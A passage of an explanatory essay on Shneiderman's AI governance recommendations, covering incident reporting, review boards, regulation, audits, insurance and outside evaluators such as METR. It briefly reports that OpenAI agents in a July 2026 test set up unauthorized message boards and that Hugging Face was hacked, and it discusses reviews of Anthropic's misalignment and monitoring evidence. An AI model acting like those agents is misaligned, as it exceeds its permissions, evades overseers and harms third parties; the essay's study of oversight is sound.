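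The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since April 1976, came out of that accident. Shneiderman names it as a model for his eighth recommendation, extensive reporting of failures and near misses. Pilots, air traffic controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators can send in reports. NASA received more than 106,000 in 2023 and has received over two million in total. Its analysts remove the names of people and companies, look for hazards and send out warnings.

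The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system but doesn't run it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognized that people in aviation would not trust a program run by the agency that punishes them. A federal rule, quoted in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*, bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes. The FAA can also waive the penalty for an unintended violation if the person reported it in time. NASA says that nobody has ever revealed a reporter's identity.

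The reports can reveal a hazard before it kills someone. Because reporting is voluntary, though, the totals don't measure how often a mistake happens, and a rise may only mean that more people have heard of the program.

AI companies appear to have no reporting system that combines these conditions. An engineer who notices a near miss can tell her employer, as the United crew did, but no body like NASA removes her name and warns the other companies, and no regulator has promised to keep her report out of an enforcement case. New incident-reporting laws require developers to disclose serious incidents, which is different from letting staff admit small mistakes without fear. Because the companies compete, a candid report may also reveal to rivals how a product works.

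AI companies could still learn a lot from each other. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models in the July attack had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May, and such boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents. A shared system for reporting incidents might have turned the early cases into a warning, if somebody noticed them at the time.

METR's position was also much weaker than NASA's. OpenAI invited METR to investigate, set the period it could examine, and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about the text, but it stands by its conclusions.

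A large company that has recorded no near misses in a year has almost certainly had some, and the lack of records is a sign that it has no system for reporting them.

### Review boards and industry standards

Shneiderman's ninth recommendation is an internal review board of managers, staff and others that meets every month to discuss failures, near misses and future plans. He models it on hospital boards, and says that Google, Microsoft and Facebook already had internal review processes for AI in 2021. Such a board can notice when small problems in different teams have the same cause. There is reason to doubt the value of a board that has never delayed or changed a product.

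The tenth is to follow standard industry practices and help write them, through bodies such as the IEEE and the International Organization for Standardization. Shneiderman also mentions work on an AI version of the Capability Maturity Model, which grades how well an organization manages its software development. Common standards should expose a company that does less than its competitors, a comparison that is impossible if the company measures safety only by its own methods. But sending people to a standards committee is easy and doesn't show that a company's engineers follow the standard.

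### Whether companies can afford it and keep it up

Critics told Shneiderman that innovation moves too fast for most teams to have time for such luxuries. He replies that companies would get safer and more reliable products if they stopped releasing partially tested software. He is probably right, but his reply doesn't address the problem of a team that will lose its customers to a faster competitor.

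In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) examined whether two established safety engineering methods suit machine learning. One of them, failure mode and effects analysis, has a team list the ways each part could fail and what would follow. They found that the methods could usefully structure the work but were difficult to fit into the industry's fast pace. The findings support Shneiderman on the benefit of such methods, but also support the critics on the difficulty of adopting them.

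Shneiderman also told VentureBeat that safety is "a good business decision". It often is, but the company that saves money on safety doesn't always bear the loss. In the July 2026 incident, Hugging Face was hacked although OpenAI was running the test. The business case is stronger where a company has to pay for the harm it causes others.

The other objection is that schedules, budgets and competition will keep any commitment to safety "modest and fleeting". Shneiderman answers that companies can publish annual safety reports with standard measures and independent oversight, and that these may take years to mature. Later evidence mostly favors the skeptics. Bughin's 2024 study of large global firms found that putting responsible AI into practice extensively "remains rare", and that companies tended to over-engineer their principles instead. At a workshop session that Shneiderman co-chaired,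 Tara Behrend of Michigan State University argued that incentives and social structures inside organizations can obscure AI's likely consequences, according to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025).

In the autumn of 2026, people who worked on AI safety began to resign publicly. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (2026), reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Speaking for himself and not the company, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that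 it slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

Two resignations are too few to judge a whole company's culture by, and people who leave in protest may not be typical of those who stay. But Robinson's departure poses a difficulty for Shneiderman's answer, because OpenAI was publishing safety reports and Robinson, who had led the writing of them, still thought that the company's culture had failed.

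Standard measures might make such reports more useful. A company could publish how many near misses its staff reported, how long repairs took and how often the review board delayed a release. But a low number of reported near misses could mean that the company is safe or that its staff are afraid to report them, and readers would need someone outside the company to find out which.

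## Submitting AI systems to independent oversight

In his last five recommendations, Shneiderman names outsiders who could check a company's claims about its own safety. He groups these recommendations under "trustworthy certification", although naming possible examiners doesn't create a certificate.

### What certification would need

A driving test shows what certification involves. The rules are public, the examiner works for someone other than the driver and watches from inside the car, and the state can refuse the license or revoke it later. An AI certificate would likewise need criteria, an independent examiner with enough access to judge the system, and consequences for failing.

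The CACM Viewpoint does not set out such a scheme. The abstract of the longer 2020 article explains certification by listing the same five kinds of organization and what each might contribute.

Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues came closer in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021), which takes financial auditing as its model. An open process would turn laws, guidelines and good practice into audit rules with only two possible results, compliant or non-compliant. Auditors would check three things:

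- The company assessed the risks before putting the system to use.
- The system keeps an audit trail.
- It follows the rules of the place and industry in which it operates.

A national oversight board for each industry would settle doubtful cases. Insurers could refuse to cover unaudited systems, courts could treat an audit as part of reasonable care, and regulators could fine companies or shut them down. Auditors might eventually need licenses, which they could lose for misconduct.

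The article outlines most of a scheme but leaves the detailed rules for others to write. It also doesn't settle who would issue a certificate or how long it would last. One co-author, Ryan Carrier, runs ForHumanity, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. The article discloses that Falco and Shneiderman were fellows there.

Yes-or-no rules work for requirements such as keeping a log, but they are much harder to write for the largest risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Companies don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, so she worries that talk of "auditing" them is premature.

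Shneiderman had already written about certification in *Designing Trust into Online Experiences* (CACM, December 2000). He advised online businesses to seek approval from third parties, but warned that privacy seals such as TRUSTe's would inspire trust "only if they develop adequate enforcement". His concern proved justified in November 2014, when the US Federal Trade Commission said that TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the yearly checks it advertised.

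Shneiderman also wrote in the 2000 article that people can rely on a computer but can trust only people and organizations, which can take responsibility and pay compensation for failures. By that reasoning, a certificate for an AI system is partly a judgment of the company behind it.

### Government regulation

Governments can fine a company, keep its product off the market or compel it to hand over information. In 2021, many industry leaders and policymakers feared that government regulation would limit innovation. Shneiderman replied that careful regulation can speed up innovation, as it did with car safety and fuel efficiency.

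The fuel example partly supports his view. In *Automobiles on Steroids* (2011), the economist Christopher Knittel estimated that car technology improved fastest in the early 1980s, when US fuel standards were rising quickly. Gasoline was also expensive then, so the standards may not have been the only cause. Knittel also calculated that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% between 1980 and 2006 if cars had kept their 1980 weight and power. Carmakers instead used much of the progress to make cars heavier and more powerful.

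Safety rules seem to have done more to spread inventions than to produce them. General Motors sold cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, about two decades before federal law required airbags in all new cars.

Regulators could measure fuel economy in miles per gallon and crash safety by the forces on a crash-test dummy. Lawmakers have no such measure for advanced AI, and American states have mostly required disclosure. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the duties in New York and California, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers the first state law to require yearly independent audits.

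| Measure | What it provides for | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | Law takes effect at the start of 2027, audits begin in 2028 |
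| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors at six companies | By December 31, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers | Since August 2, 2026 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a public violation may matter more than the fine.

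The White House accord, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have those standards. Shneiderman had complained that an earlier US memorandum offered ten principles for AI and then backed away by suggesting voluntary standards, and he could fairly make the same complaint about the accord.

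The European Union has gone furthest. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also provides for an approved body to examine and certify some "high-risk" systems, and that body can later suspend or withdraw the certificate. But makers of most hiring and credit software may assess their own compliance. *Frontier AI auditing*, a proposal for outside review of the leading developers, cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning against too much self-certification.

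The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

### Audits by accounting firms

Accounting firms examine companies' financial statements, and Shneiderman suggests that they develop ways to review AI projects too. An auditor who finds a serious problem can refuse to approve the accounts, which alarms investors and lenders. Shneiderman adds that these firms often work closely with a client's internal audit committee, so the client is likely to follow their advice.

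An auditor's close ties to its client can also corrupt an audit. Falco and colleagues say that audited accounts are generally reliable, but mention Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, as an exception. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. Fees that large give an auditor a strong reason to avoid offending its client.

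New York City has required AI audits since July 2023. Its Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software every year for racial and gender bias, and they must publish the results and notify applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers recruited 155 students to look for audit reports and notices as job seekers would. The students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and asking the employers for corrections, the researchers had audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

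The low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough to be covered, and outsiders cannot tell exempt employers from those that ignore the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

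The published results looked suspiciously good, with only 9 of 386 ratios below 0.80, the rough warning level for bias in hiring. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market do worse than that, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could help an applicant sue, so an employer may decide it is safer not to publish.

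The city also left much of the audit undefined. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found only 44 public audit reports as of November 2024. In December 2025, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

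For the most advanced AI, nonprofit researchers have so far done much of the work that Shneiderman wanted accountants to do. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 it raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims their makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to a cybersecurity writer's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

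Three members of METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), then examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the rating was probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also said that the company's evidence was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and that unpublished examples made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

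The reviewers could not establish that the models were safe. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing.

Access has improved since then. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR used its wider access for two documents published on November 5. In one, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI doing research had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's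 early-warning threshold.

The public can't fully check how METR reached its views. METR disclosed in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. Anthropic also sets the thresholds, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

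In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges answers no, arguing that METR's staff have social ties to AI companies that would disqualify a financial auditor, and that METR has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The second point is hard to dispute, because METR cannot stop a release. But METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is useful, though far from certification. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

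### Insurance

An insurer can set conditions for covering a system, and charge more or refuse cover if the customer doesn't meet them. Many businesses can't operate without cover. Shneiderman cites building safety as a precedent, because insurers have long required builders to follow codes for structural strength, fire and flooding. He borrows the idea of "a building code for building code" from Carl Landwehr, who proposed similar standards for software in CACM in February 2015.

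Building codes draw on long experience of how buildings fail. Engineers know how much weight a beam can hold, but they can't yet calculate from a model's design which requests will make it behave badly. A code for AI could still include sensible requirements such as logs, tested backups and limits on what an agent may do.

Insurers also need to estimate how often losses will happen and determine who caused them. Falco and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that crashes because a garage disturbed its sensors while repairing a flat tire. An audit trail would help show whether the carmaker or the garage should pay. The University of Maryland's *Making AI safe with independent audits* (2021) suggests rewarding a documented safety record with lower premiums.

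Insurers have so far sold cover for AI risks but have also moved to exclude them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One broker told the newspaper that the industry could pay for a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not for a single AI mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. Such a mistake is a real danger when thousands of businesses use the same model.

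Specialist firms have started to fill the gap. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, an arrangement very close to what Shneiderman had in mind.

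These policies work best for failures that someone can measure and price. They also depend on courts and lawmakers making companies pay for the harm they cause.

### Civil society groups

Campaigners can test publicly available products and publish what they find, though they usually can't demand a company's data or order it to change anything. Shneiderman's example is the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, which he credits with getting large companies to reduce bias in their facial recognition products within two years.

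In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products were wrong about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time but did far worse on darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

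| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same test, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies from the first audit improved a great deal, while the two newcomers, Kairos and Amazon, had error rates like those the others had started with. This suggests that publicly naming the companies made a difference, though nobody knows how Kairos and Amazon would have scored in 2017. The first three companies also knew the test by the second audit, so their products may have improved less on other photographs.

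Guessing gender is also a different task from matching a suspect's face to a database, the police use that worries people most. Shneiderman says the group's pressure influenced leading companies' decisions to stop selling facial recognition to police in spring 2020. He also mentions the wider movement against racial bias in policing, whose influence is hard to separate from the group's.

This kind of audit works only if outsiders can try the product and a test can reveal the harm. Gebru and Buolamwini could send photographs to a public service, but a campaign group can't examine a model that a company uses only internally.

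### Professional bodies and research institutes

Professional bodies can write standards and expel members, and research institutes can develop tests and publish evidence. Shneiderman cites the AI Incident Database as an example of what they can contribute. It began at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies helped found. Anyone can submit a report of harm from AI, and editors decide whether to include it.

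The database lets designers learn from other people's failures, but it relies mostly on published reports, so it probably misses failures that companies keep quiet. Falco and colleagues wanted to require companies to publish anonymous incident data, which would go beyond aviation's voluntary system.

Shneiderman also reports the concern that industry experts dominate professional organizations and push for weaker standards. He proposes more diverse participation and open reporting. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* goes further, arguing that industry-led standards and audits lack credibility. It proposes a separate board to set audit standards, as in financial accounting. After Enron, the United States created a public watchdog to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but there appears to be no comparable body for AI auditors.

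Shneiderman acknowledges that the leading companies often have far larger budgets, systems and datasets than academic centers. He hoped that research centers with industry support could help, and in 2021 he named OpenAI as one that might contribute to "more effective governance". OpenAI had set up a profit-making arm in 2019, so by then it had a commercial interest in how governments regulated AI. It is now one of the six companies that have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors.
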